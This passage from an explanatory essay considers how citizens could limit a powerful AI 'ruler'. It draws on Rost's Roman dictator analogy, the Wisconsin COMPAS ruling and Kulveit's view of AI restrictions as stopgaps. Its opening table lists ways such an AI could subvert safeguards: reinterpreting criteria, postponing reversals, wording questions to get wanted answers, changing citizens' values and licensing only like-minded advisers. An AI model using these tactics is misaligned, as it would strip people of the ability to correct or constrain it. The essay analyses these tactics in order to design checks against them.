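| Correct only plainly inferior choices | Count fewer considerations, so that more choices look inferior | A court that decides what counts |
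| Use only reversible measures | Keep postponing the reversal because it would "harm" citizens | An expiry date that only citizens can extend |
| Require active choice | Word the question to get the answer it wants, or override some answers as mistakes | An independent body that writes the question and carries out the answers |
| Let citizens set the criterion | Reinterpret it, or change citizens' values before the next consultation | Consultations that the ruler doesn't run |
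| Allow competing advisers | License only advisers that share its criterion | Advisers with their own funding, data and legal protection |

Each safeguard in the last column takes some authority away from the ruler. If all of them worked, the AI would be one powerful institution among several rather than a ruler as defined here. Citizens who want reliable limits therefore have to withhold some power from the start.

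Citizens can't rely on a ruler's benevolence to preserve the limits. A benevolent ruler that is sure of its criterion will see each person who opts out as someone it has failed to help, whereas a selfish ruler might leave Helen's opt-out alone because her savings don't matter to it.

Rost's historical parallel is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned immediately. But he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him if he hadn't. An AI ruler that was far more capable than its citizens would have to accept limits it could overcome. Its designers could try to make it want to accept them, but they would first have to solve the problem of giving it the right goals. Or they could try to make the limits impossible to evade, but nobody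 has shown how to do this for such a system. Rost also argues that people must be able to use an override with the abilities they already have. If they first had to prove that the ruler was wrong, they might never be able to use it.

The simplest way to withhold power from AI systems is to let them advise but not decide. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm, when sentencing offenders, but ruled that the score could not determine the sentence and had to come with warnings about its limitations. The distinction between advising and deciding works as long as judges can still assess a case for themselves, and it would be harder to maintain if they couldn't follow the adviser's reasoning.

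Restricting AI may also mean giving up benefits. Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight and restrictions on AI autonomy, but they expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more benefits people forgo under a restriction, the stronger their incentive to evade it, and a country that keeps its restrictions may fall behind one that doesn't. They think such limits will last only if countries coordinate, and they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing people from gradually losing power to AI.
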